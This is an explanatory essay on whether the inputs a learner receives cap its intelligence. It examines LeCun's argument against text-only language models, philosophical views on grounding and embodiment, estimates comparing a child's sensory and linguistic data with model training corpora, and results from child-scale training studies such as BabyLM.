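# Do a Learning System's Inputs Limit How Intelligent It Can Become?

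## The claim and what it takes to test it

Philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about how far a learner's inputs limit its intelligence. Inputs are everything a system receives from outside while it learns, including text, images, sensor readings, feedback, and the results of its own actions. A learner's prior is what it has before any input arrives, such as a brain structure that evolution shaped or the design of an artificial neural network. Today the dispute is mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting text, and critics hold that text contains too little information about the world for them ever to match a human mind.

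The idea is much older than computers. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) recounts in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Thomas Aquinas held that nothing enters the intellect except through the senses, and David Hume traced every simple idea to a sense impression, while Plato and Descartes thought that a mind could think without senses. John Locke popularised the picture of the newborn mind as a blank slate. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) traces that picture in *On the Measure of Intelligence* from Aristotle through Locke to present-day engineers who imagine a mind as a randomly initialised network that gets all its skills from training data. Chollet thinks the picture is wrong because nobody can learn from data without some assumptions about it, and people are born with useful ones.

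Alan Turing brought the idea into computing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed that engineers program a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He divided the making of an adult mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience, which amount to a prior and two kinds of input. He hoped that the initial state would resemble a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He thought the machine could do without legs or eyes, because the example of Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, showed that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But he argued that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of them, so the teacher needs another channel too. He was unsure whether to start with an abstract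 activity such as chess or to buy the machine the best sense organs available, and he recommended trying both.

### The argument, premise by premise

The best-known holder of the claim today is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In 2022 Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, gave it an uncompromising wording: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", even if the training lasts until the heat death of the universe. Spelled out, the argument runs:

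1. A system can know only what its inputs and its prior determine.
2. Human-level intelligence needs knowledge that only certain inputs can supply.
3. Current models do not receive those inputs.
4. So current models cannot reach human-level intelligence.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "determine" means. If it means that the inputs must state each piece of knowledge outright, the premise is false, since a student who knows the axioms of arithmetic can prove that there are infinitely many primes without being told. If it covers whatever a system could work out from what it has, the premise is close to a truism, because a learner has nothing else to work from. The second reading is the fair one, so a critic has to defend premise 2 by showing that text omits some knowledge and that no reasoning from text, with any workable prior, could recover it.

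Browning and LeCun argue that any way of representing the world keeps some information and drops the rest. Language represents discrete objects, their properties and their relations well, but it deals badly with irregular shapes, moving objects and the adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. Similarly, a musical score and a recording keep different information about a piece, and both differ from being able to play it. People can understand short, ambiguous sentences because they share a large nonlinguistic understanding of the situation, which a text-only model lacks. Browning and LeCun grant that predicting text forces a model to learn real skills, including explaining jokes and solving word problems, but they think the resulting understanding stays shallow.

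All this makes a good case that text leaves things out. To justify "never", they also need to show that the missing things are necessary for the rest of what a human mind does, and they offer much less support for that. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They pointed out that the models of 2022 could attend to roughly a paragraph at a time. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, accepts up to a million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The old limit came from engineering and had little to do with language.

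### Four kinds of input, three kinds of limit

"Inputs" can refer to four different things, and a system may be short of one while it has plenty of the others.

- Amount: somebody who has heard fifty hours of Portuguese follows less of a film than somebody who has heard five thousand.
- Variety, meaning how many kinds of input (or modalities) a system gets, such as text, sound and touch: a person can read every review of a restaurant and still not know how the soup tastes.
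- Interaction: a passenger who has sat beside a driver for ten years may still be unable to park the car.
- Transfer, the effect of learning one thing on performance in another: a chess player who plans ten moves ahead at the board may be hopeless at planning a kitchen renovation.

Transfer is on the list, though it is not strictly an input, because it determines how far one input can substitute for another. If what a system learns from text carries over to physical tasks, its lack of physical experience matters less.

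"Limit" is equally vague. It can mean a ceiling, which is a level the learner can never pass. Someone who sees only the outside of a sealed envelope can never learn which card is inside, however long they study it. A missing input may instead slow learning, as when a baker without a recipe spoils thirty loaves to learn what she could have read in a minute. Or it may leave gaps in particular skills. A person born without a sense of smell would make a poor perfumer but can become a fine judge or engineer.

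LeCun's own remarks in 2026 include all three versions of the claim. Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company, quotes him as saying that AI will never reach human level "by just training on text", which is a claim about a ceiling. He makes an exception there for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is the substance of the reasoning, and that is a claim about profile. At a Paris conference in June, Observer reported, he called better language models one possible path but "kind of a slow way", which is a claim about speed. By September he was telling students at Sciences Po that such models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). LeCun may not have weighed every word when speaking, and he has a company to promote, but the three versions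 need different evidence.

A single text-trained system that passes the supposed ceiling would refute it, but repeated failures can't prove the ceiling exists, because the next system might succeed. To test a claim about speed, researchers have to compare how much data two learners need to acquire the same skill. To test a claim about profile, they have to test each skill separately. In practice, slow learning can also have the same effect as a ceiling. A learner that would need a thousand times more text than humanity has written to reach some level won't reach it, whether or not it could in principle.

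### Two senses of intelligence

The answer also depends on what intelligence means. It can mean the range of tasks a system can do, or how efficiently the system picks up skills it does not yet have. Chollet defines it in the second sense, as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into new skills across some scope of tasks, taking into account how far those tasks differ from what it has already encountered. By this definition, if two systems with similar priors get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

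Chollet prefers this because skill alone is a misleading sign of intelligence. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system any level of skill at a given task. We infer intelligence when a person plays chess well because nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may have gained its skill in a way that helps it with nothing else.

In the first sense, a missing input directly lowers intelligence by narrowing the range of tasks the system can do. In the second, the measure already accounts for how much experience the system has had, so a system with poor inputs can be unskilled without being unintelligent. Inputs may still matter in the second sense, because what a model learns in its first months of training can act as a prior when it learns new tasks.

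Chollet adds that generality is always relative to a scope. Humans are specialists too, good at finding a route on a flat map but helpless with puzzles in four dimensions. So any claim that a system is "human-level" has to list the tasks it covers. A program without a body would fail if the list included riding a bicycle, but we would learn little from that failure. We would need to test whether it can do the work that people do through a screen.

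### Senses, grounding and bodies

Chalmers rejects premise 2 in its most general form, the thesis that thought itself requires senses. That thesis draws on the demand for grounding, a link between a word or symbol and the thing it stands for, through perception, action or some other causal route. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery, but could at least do arithmetic. He finds such a being conceivable, then considers whether theories that tie concepts to sensory experience, the environment or the body give a reason to think it impossible. He argues that in each case the evidence favours a weak version of the theory, on which some concepts have such ties, over the strong version, on which all of them do.

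A pure thinker could therefore think about itself, about logic and causes, and about the abstract structure of the physical world. It could not fully have the concepts "red", "loud" or "walking". With language, it could also think about many other things, including water and Barack Obama, because people's use of those words traces back causally to the things themselves. On this view, text already provides one kind of grounding.

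Chalmers argues that a system without senses could still think, though it would lack some abilities. He leaves open whether any given training method would produce such a thinker, or how long it would take. He thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop thought.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) hypothesises that general intelligence requires embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body through which a system senses and acts. One contributor, the neuroscientist Joe Paton, asks how a language model can understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. A large part of the paper's case is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But those examples are also all alive, so we can't tell from them which shared feature intelligence depends on.

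Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, make a similar reply, then consider the properties of intelligence separately. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, citing the fluency of language models as proof, but that the other three do. An agent with goals must rank some states of its environment above others, and symbols alone don't provide a ranking. They think it must also act and observe the results to understand causes. But a program can do all this in any environment with consistent rules, including the internet. Their example is an agent on a server that writes its own tools and earns money online, with a cooperative human to handle tasks such as bank transfers.

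They concede that having a body makes it far more efficient to learn physical intuition, the feel for how objects fall and slide, and may be the only practical way to learn it. But in principle, enough images and computing power would also work, so the lack of a body would slow learning without putting a ceiling on it.

Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They hold that intelligence does not require physical intuition, which follows from their definition but will not persuade anyone who judges intelligence by the full human range of tasks. They leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. Part of their disagreement with Fellous and colleagues is over the word "embodiment", which they reserve for presence in physical space and Fellous and colleagues extend to agents in simulated worlds.

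### What current models receive

Premise 3 is a factual claim, and the facts have changed since 2022. Developers build a leading model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. They have the model guess the next token in a passage, then adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right guess more likely. They repeat this across a vast collection of data. Images can go through the same process once software has turned them into tokens. For one leading model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which software generates.

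Next comes post-training, for which Google DeepMind lists examples of instructions, human preferences and data for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, people use the model as an agent. Software runs it in a loop in which the model issues a command, such as to run code or click on a page, receives the result, and issues the next command. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in this kind of work, including coding and computer use. The model does not normally learn anything lasting from it because, as Fellous and colleagues point out, running a language model leaves its weights unchanged.

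Leading models are no longer text-only. Opus 5 takes in images as well as text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a multimodal model trained on audio, video, images and text. Reinforcement learning also gives models feedback on their own actions, at least inside software. Google DeepMind does not list touch, smell or the feel of a moving limb among its kinds of training data. Premise 3 holds for those three, fails for images and sound, and is partly true of interaction.

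The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) takes its title from LeCun's comparison of a child's visual data with all the text online. In the article, he objects that language models get images only as tokens mixed in with text, and so miss most of what makes the physical world work. He wants to build a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he would train it on noisy data such as video, audio and scientific measurements. The model would predict an abstract summary of a scene and ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as where each droplet lands when a bottle smashes.

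However, a model that makes poor use of thousands of hours of video does not lack video. If LeCun is right about tokens, the problem is the prior, meaning the network's design and what its designers train it to predict, and a different design could do better with the same recordings. That may well be true, but it is a different argument from the one in the premises, and adding more senses would not solve the problem.

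## How much data a child and a language model receive

LeCun's best-known argument about language models compares how much data they and children receive. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, he told a Paris audience that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. He said a four-year-old has already taken in about as many bytes through the eyes alone.

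### LeCun's arithmetic

The calculation behind these totals comes from an interview that 杨 (2026) wrote up for the Chinese site DoNews in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The article, dated 30 November 2026, describes the interview as recent, but the clip appears to be older, so the article's date is not a reliable guide to when LeCun gave these numbers.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours (roughly 11 hours a day), or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. The optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes through them. Developers train a large language model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text that is publicly available. At three bytes per token, that is 6 to 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴. The child's total is larger by a factor of less than two, and these estimates are too rough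 for that difference to be meaningful.

LeCun used to claim that the child had a much bigger lead over the language model. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the optic nerves at about 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child 10¹⁵ bytes. He put the text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a data scientist's notes on the argument, derives the 20 megabytes from two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, at 10 bytes per fibre per second, and gives the conclusion that the child has seen "50 times more data". Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him on another occasion using 1 megabyte a second, "give or take". That works out at 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which he again rounded up to 10¹⁴.

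The child's lead fell from 50 times the model's data to a tie mainly because LeCun cut his estimate for each optic nerve fibre from 10 bytes per second to one, which shrank the child's total tenfold. Meanwhile, the text grew from 10 trillion tokens to 20 or 30 trillion, and his estimate of the time needed to read it rose from 170,000 years to 400,000. He also counted three bytes per token instead of two, which makes the same text take up 50% more space. Two bytes can number only 65,536 different tokens, so a model with a larger vocabulary needs three.

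The correction matters because LeCun used the gap to argue that text has "just not enough information" to build a world model, as he told Fridman. If the child and the model have received about the same number of bytes, that number can't explain why the child is better at clearing a table and the model is better at bar exams. The difference must come from what the bytes contain or what each learner does with them.

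### What the optic nerve carries

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured the flow of information from the guinea pig retina. They showed the retina short films of natural movement, repeating each 60 to 100 times, and recorded the electrical pulses of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. A cell's pulses vary during a film. Variation that recurs at every showing must reflect the film, and the rest is noise. Subtracting the noise from the total variation leaves the information.

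Each type of cell averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second. The guinea pig's retina has about 100,000 ganglion cells, which together send about 875,000 bits a second, or 1.1 bytes a second per fibre. A human retina has roughly ten times as many of these cells. If they send data at the same rate, two human eyes send about 2.2 megabytes a second, which is close to LeCun's newer figure and about a ninth of his older one.

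Measurements in other animals are similar. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell in awake mice. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists rates from under 2 bits a second, for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, to 21 for one group of guinea pig cells. Rates in this range would give a four-year-old a total of between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

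LeCun's older figure of 20 megabytes a second would require every fibre to carry 80 bits a second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the nerve's maximum capacity by assuming a very strong stimulus that makes each fibre fire 50 times a second. At 2 bits per pulse, each fibre would carry 100 bits a second. The 20-megabyte figure is therefore close to the nerve's maximum capacity, while the 2-megabyte figure is close to what it carries on an ordinary day.

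Even the lower figure is probably too high. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although they knew that neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene and send some of the same information. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so doubling the rate counts much of the scene twice. The human figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from guinea pigs. But these problems are unlikely to make the factor of 50 correct.

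### Raw bytes, compressed bits and useful bits

Counting at the optic nerve is a somewhat arbitrary choice, and counting elsewhere gives a very different total. An online post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, counts from the eye's 130 million light receptors, adds the other senses, and estimates 159 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) by the age of thirty. Commenters replied that the retina discards nearly all of the visual data before it reaches the nerve. The author recalculated using 10 million bits a second for the nerve, allowing for sleep, and got 0.78 petabytes, about 1/200 of the first estimate.

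The data rate keeps falling further into the brain. According to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, about 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, 10⁴ arrive at the input layer of the visual cortex, and perhaps 100 or fewer reach awareness. The review's figure for the retina's output is about a tenth of what Koch and colleagues' measurements imply for a human eye. At that rate, a four-year-old would have received only about a tenth as much data as LeCun's text corpus contains.

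The retina can discard so much because most of what reaches it is redundant and can be predicted from the rest of the scene. Suppose you photograph a wall clock with a 12-megapixel camera. At three bytes per pixel, the raw image takes up 36 megabytes. A compression program can shrink it to a few megabytes with little visible loss, since one patch of white wall looks much like the next. If you only want to know the time to the nearest minute, you need fewer than 10 bits, because the hands have 720 possible positions. An antiques dealer who wants to estimate the age of the clock's case needs different information from the same photograph.

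Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured the information in a message by how hard it is to predict. An easily guessed letter adds almost nothing, and English carries about 1 bit per character, though a computer normally uses 8 to store one. Zheng and Meister use this measure to calculate how fast people process information. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which is about 10 bits a second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds to learn which of some 2⁶⁵ arrangements it is in, which is a rate of 12 bits a second. Across the tasks they reviewed, the rates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

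At 10 bits a second, a four-year-old's waking life adds up to 72 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the text corpus. Counting at the cones, the eye's receptors for colour and detail, gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ bytes for the same four years. Both counts are defensible, but they differ by a factor of about 300 million.

The low figure, however, includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that adding the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. His objection is particularly relevant here because critics think text is weakest on skilled movement.

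Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain might also learn a lot from images that a person never consciously notices. They discuss an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Kittens normally see edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a 40-degree range, a change that amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. That figure is correct only for a learner that already knows to track the angles of edges. A network that starts from random weights has to learn this too, so the small number partly reflects how much the kitten's brain had in place before the experiment.

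LeCun accepts that video is redundant and considers this an advantage. His reason, recorded in Le's notes, is that a model that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs redundancy, because otherwise it would have nothing to predict them from. He is right. Random noise, for example, has no redundancy, so it can't be compressed, and a learner can learn nothing from it. But redundancy also makes the byte count a poor measure of what a learner can gain, which depends on how many distinct patterns the data contains. A second year of looking at the same kitchen adds as many bytes as the first but far fewer new patterns.

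Text is redundant too. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a blog post arguing that children do not really learn from less data, points out that people write about the same politics, food and sport day after day. Still, text compresses much less than video. Suppose a token is three-quarters of a word and a word has five characters. At 1 bit per character, 20 to 30 trillion tokens compress to roughly 10¹³ bytes, about a seventh of LeCun's figure. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman said that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of it may be worth more than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that the world is much richer than language can express and that people plan physical tasks without words. That may be so, but this argument is about what text leaves out and no longer depends on the number of bytes.

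### Counting in words

If we count only language, a child receives far less data than a language model. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech about 100,000. That adds up to between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. A twenty-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for much of their youth may have reached 400 million.

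Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is nearly 30,000 times as many words as the bookish twenty-year-old has received, almost 200,000 times as many as the five-year-old in the talkative home, and nearly 2 million times as many as the five-year-old who heard the least. Frank notes that this last child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

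Part of the gap may arise because researchers test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. But adults have received only a tiny fraction of the language that models have, and they pass most of the same tests, so better-matched tests would not close the gap. Frank offers three explanations, which may all be partly true: children start with useful knowledge or constraints from evolution, they connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn through conversation with people who simplify their speech.

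The second explanation is that the 10¹⁴ bytes of vision might allow a child to learn language from so few words. A child who hears "spoon" while holding one gets information about spoons that a text-only model has to piece together from thousands of sentences. The totals are compatible with this explanation, but they would be the same if vision contributed nothing to language and evolution entirely explained why a child needs so few words.

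### What evolution supplies

All these counts start at birth, but the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks much of the relevant learning happened earlier. He argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

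Zador describes two nested learning processes. Evolution slowly adjusts the genome over generations, and each animal learns quickly within its lifetime. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to get from training what an animal gets from both. On this view, comparing a model's training text with a child's four or five years of experience understates the child's input, because the child also benefits from the experience of countless ancestors.

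However, all that experience had to pass through the genome. The genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four chemical letters (2 bits), so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The amount that concerns the brain must be much lower, since this limit counts every base as helping to wire it. Zador compares the limit with the size of a complete wiring plan. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying each one's target among 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, for a total of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is some 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, so evolution can pass on rules for building a brain but not a full list of its connections.

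A prior of 0.8 gigabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's text corpus, could still be very powerful, because the size of the genome limits how much information a brain can inherit but not what the brain can do with it. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador also mentions the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which takes one line to write but an enormous amount of computation to carry out.

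Zador and three colleagues later tested how much ability can fit through such a bottleneck (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They trained one artificial network to recognise handwritten digits, and a second, which acted as a genome, to generate the first one's weights. The second network had 322 times fewer parameters than the first, but the digit-reader it generated got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

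In a similar test with colour photographs, the networks with inherited weights started far ahead but then learned no faster than a blank network would from the same level. When the researchers gave the digit-reader pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a blank network. Early layers inherited from the photograph task did help with reading house numbers. These are small networks on simple tasks, but they show that a system can have good innate skills without being able to learn new things quickly. The ability to learn quickly, rather than innate skills, would explain how children learn language from so few words.

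One commenter on *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* rejects the analogy between evolution and training, arguing that evolution is much closer to an engineer's choice of network design, learning rule and goals. If so, engineers already supply the counterpart of the genome when they design a model, and the model's trillions of words correspond directly to the child's millions. If Zador is right, some of those words make up for what a child inherits through evolution. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Zador also says that the genome encodes wiring rules rather than ready-made knowledge.

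### Does the amount of data set a ceiling?

The table compares the main figures. The totals for age four assume 5.76 × 10⁷ waking seconds. They also assume two eyes, except in the rows for the visual cortex and behaviour, where the rate is for the whole person.

| What is counted | Rate or assumption | Total | Source of the rate or count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision to age four, at the cones | 1.6 billion bits/s per eye | 2 × 10¹⁶ bytes | Zheng and Meister |
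| Vision to age four, optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 20 megabytes/s | 10¹⁵ bytes | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Vision to age four, optic nerves (LeCun, later) | 2 megabytes/s | 10¹⁴ bytes | 杨 |
| Vision to age four, optic nerves (scaled from guinea pigs) | 2.2 megabytes/s | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes | Koch and colleagues |
| Vision to age four, entering the visual cortex | 10⁴ bits/s | 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes | *The restless brain* |
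| Behaviour to age four | 10 bits/s | 7 × 10⁷ bytes | Zheng and Meister |
| Model's text (LeCun, 2024) | 10 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Model's text (LeCun, later) | 20–30 trillion tokens, 3 bytes each | 6–9 × 10¹³ bytes | 杨 |
| Human genome | 3 billion bases, 2 bits each | at most 0.8 × 10⁹ bytes | Zheng and Meister |
| Words heard by age five | 0.1–1 million a month | 6 × 10⁶ to 6 × 10⁷ words | Frank |
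| Words heard and read by age twenty | as above, plus books at the high end | 3 × 10⁷ to 4 × 10⁸ words | Frank |
| Llama 3.1's text | 15 trillion tokens, 0.75 words each | 1.1 × 10¹³ words | Meta |

These figures give no reason to think that text is too small to hold what a person knows. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would receive less than 4 gigabytes. Adding the genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes. Even after compression, the text that models train on is about 2,000 times larger. If Sauerbrei is right about movement, 5 gigabytes is an underestimate, but a 2,000-fold difference leaves a lot of room for error. The text may still lack the particular facts that a mind needs, however large it is.

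Visual data is also plentiful. According to Le's notes, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every 30 minutes. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years training systems to predict missing parts of videos, with very poor results. They had similar trouble with images. The same network learned much more useful features from labelled pictures than from filling in missing patches. This again suggests that the problem is the prior.

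The gap in words is better evidence about how fast a system learns than about how intelligent it can become. Children learn much more than language models from the same number of words, and errors in the estimates are too small to explain the difference. To find out whether children owe this to their senses, their conversations or their genes, researchers need to train models on as much data as a child receives and vary one of these factors at a time.

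## Whether children learn faster because of their data or because of how they learn

Of Frank's explanations for why children need so few words, an evolved head start would be an advantage in the learner, while sight, touch and simplified speech would be advantages mostly in the data. Researchers can test which kind of advantage matters by training a model on a child's input. If the model learns about as well as a child, children's advantage comes from their input, and if it learns much worse, the advantage comes from how children learn.

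Researchers can only give a model what somebody has recorded. A transcript leaves out the tone of voice and the scene. A head-mounted camera captures the scene but not touch, what the child was paying attention to, or how it felt to reach for something and knock it over. If a model fails to learn what a child learns, it may be a worse learner, or it may lack something that the recording left out. A success is easier to interpret, provided that the model was not trained on the same sentences hundreds of times or with help from another model trained on far more text.

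### Child-directed speech as training text

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained the same models on different texts. They used two small, older designs, GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words. They trained each from scratch on five collections of text, one at a time, with about 29 million words in each collection. The first was CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. The others were Wikipedia; film and television subtitles; a mixture of speech, books and encyclopedia articles; and family conversations invented by GPT-4.

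They tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They tested word meaning by correlating the model's word-similarity scores with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 | Word meaning, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa | Word meaning, RoBERTa |
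|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Invented conversations | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| Mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Child-directed speech came last or close to last in every column, even though the grammar test uses vocabulary that suits it. The order of the conversations made no clear difference. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on grammar when the conversations were ordered from the youngest child to the oldest, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the sentences within each conversation lowered the scores slightly.

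The researchers conclude that children learn efficiently because of how they learn, not because they have better data. Their experiment rules out one data explanation, that the wording of child-directed speech is especially useful to any learner. But it tested only the words. About 90% of the archive comes from conversations with children aged two to five, and the average utterance is four words long. A child who hears "Put it in there" can see the block and the box, but a model that gets only the words learns very little from the sentence.

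In a follow-up called *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) asked why some children's input makes better training text than others'. They trained separate models on speech recorded in each of 20 English-speaking homes, with about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per home. They also trained models on mixtures of several homes and on all 2.8 million tokens together. More text helped with grammar, where GPT-2 scored 58.1% when trained on the largest single home and 67.1% when trained on all of them. But it stayed within a percentage point of chance on tests of whether it could apply facts about a category to its members or tell plausible situations from implausible ones.

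Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different homes had scores that differed by several points. The researchers measured 175 features of each training set to find which ones predicted the scores. The most consistent predictors included how strongly each word predicts the next, how varied the grammatical patterns are, and how much the child and the caregiver each say. This fits research showing that varied and complex speech helps children. But several of the top features partly measure quantity, and with 175 features and only 25 overlapping training sets, some will look important by chance. The models also predicted the age at which children learn each word no better than a simple count of word frequency did.

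### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, takes the opposite approach by limiting the amount of text and inviting researchers to improve the model. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The higher limit comes from an estimate that American children hear 3 to 7 million words a year. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at up to 100 million by the age of twelve.

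Wilcox and colleagues report that in the first year, the best models came within a few percentage points of people on a test of ordinary English grammar. However, the winner had gone through its text hundreds of times. Children may replay some of what they hear in memory, but they don't hear the same conversation 300 times. Since 2025 the organisers have limited models to about ten passes through their text.

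GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had the best score on that grammar test among the entries reviewed in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). It learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for an individual person.

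Models do much worse on constructions that are rare in what children hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child moves the second "is" and asks, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner that moved the first "is" would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on up to 100 million words barely beat guessing on such questions, whatever the text contained. Linguists have long used such cases to argue that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues think the results neither refute nor prove that argument, because a different model without built-in grammar might still succeed.

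The competition also provides good evidence that the learner matters. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and several versions of GPT-BERT on the same texts, with ten passes each. With 100 million words, GPT-2 averaged 55.4 on the language tasks and the best GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. With only 10 million words, the best GPT-BERT averaged 57.3, still higher than GPT-2 with ten times as much text. Part of the gain may come from tuning rather than design, since the organisers meant GPT-2 as a naive baseline.

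Most of the successful entries changed the model or its training goal. One 2025 winner was trained to fill in text with a varying share of its words missing, and another was trained with a focus on the words it predicted least well. Many teams arranged the text from simple to complex, but this brought no consistent improvement. Progress has also slowed, and none of the 2025 entries in the 100-million-word category beat the GPT-BERT models the organisers had trained.

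The successful entrants also did not owe their results to text that resembles a child's input. Bazin and colleagues calculate that child-directed speech made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text, and one of the 2025 winners used none. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first in a new multilingual category of the 2026 round when it was submitted, partly by using a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. The rules allow this, but such text is a poor stand-in for a child's input because the model that prepared it was trained on far more text than any child encounters.

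Two other categories came closer to testing whether the senses and conversation explain the gap. In the multimodal category, entrants could train on images as well as text, with half of the words paired with pictures. No entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 averaged 19.9 overall, against 31.1 for the organisers' best model. In the interaction category, added in 2025, a small model could learn from a larger one. The winner had the small model finish stories, which a Llama model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above the organisers' interactive model at 54.1 and well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. The organisers dropped both as separate categories for 2026 because they had attracted too few entries and had not produced better models (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes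 Multilingual*).

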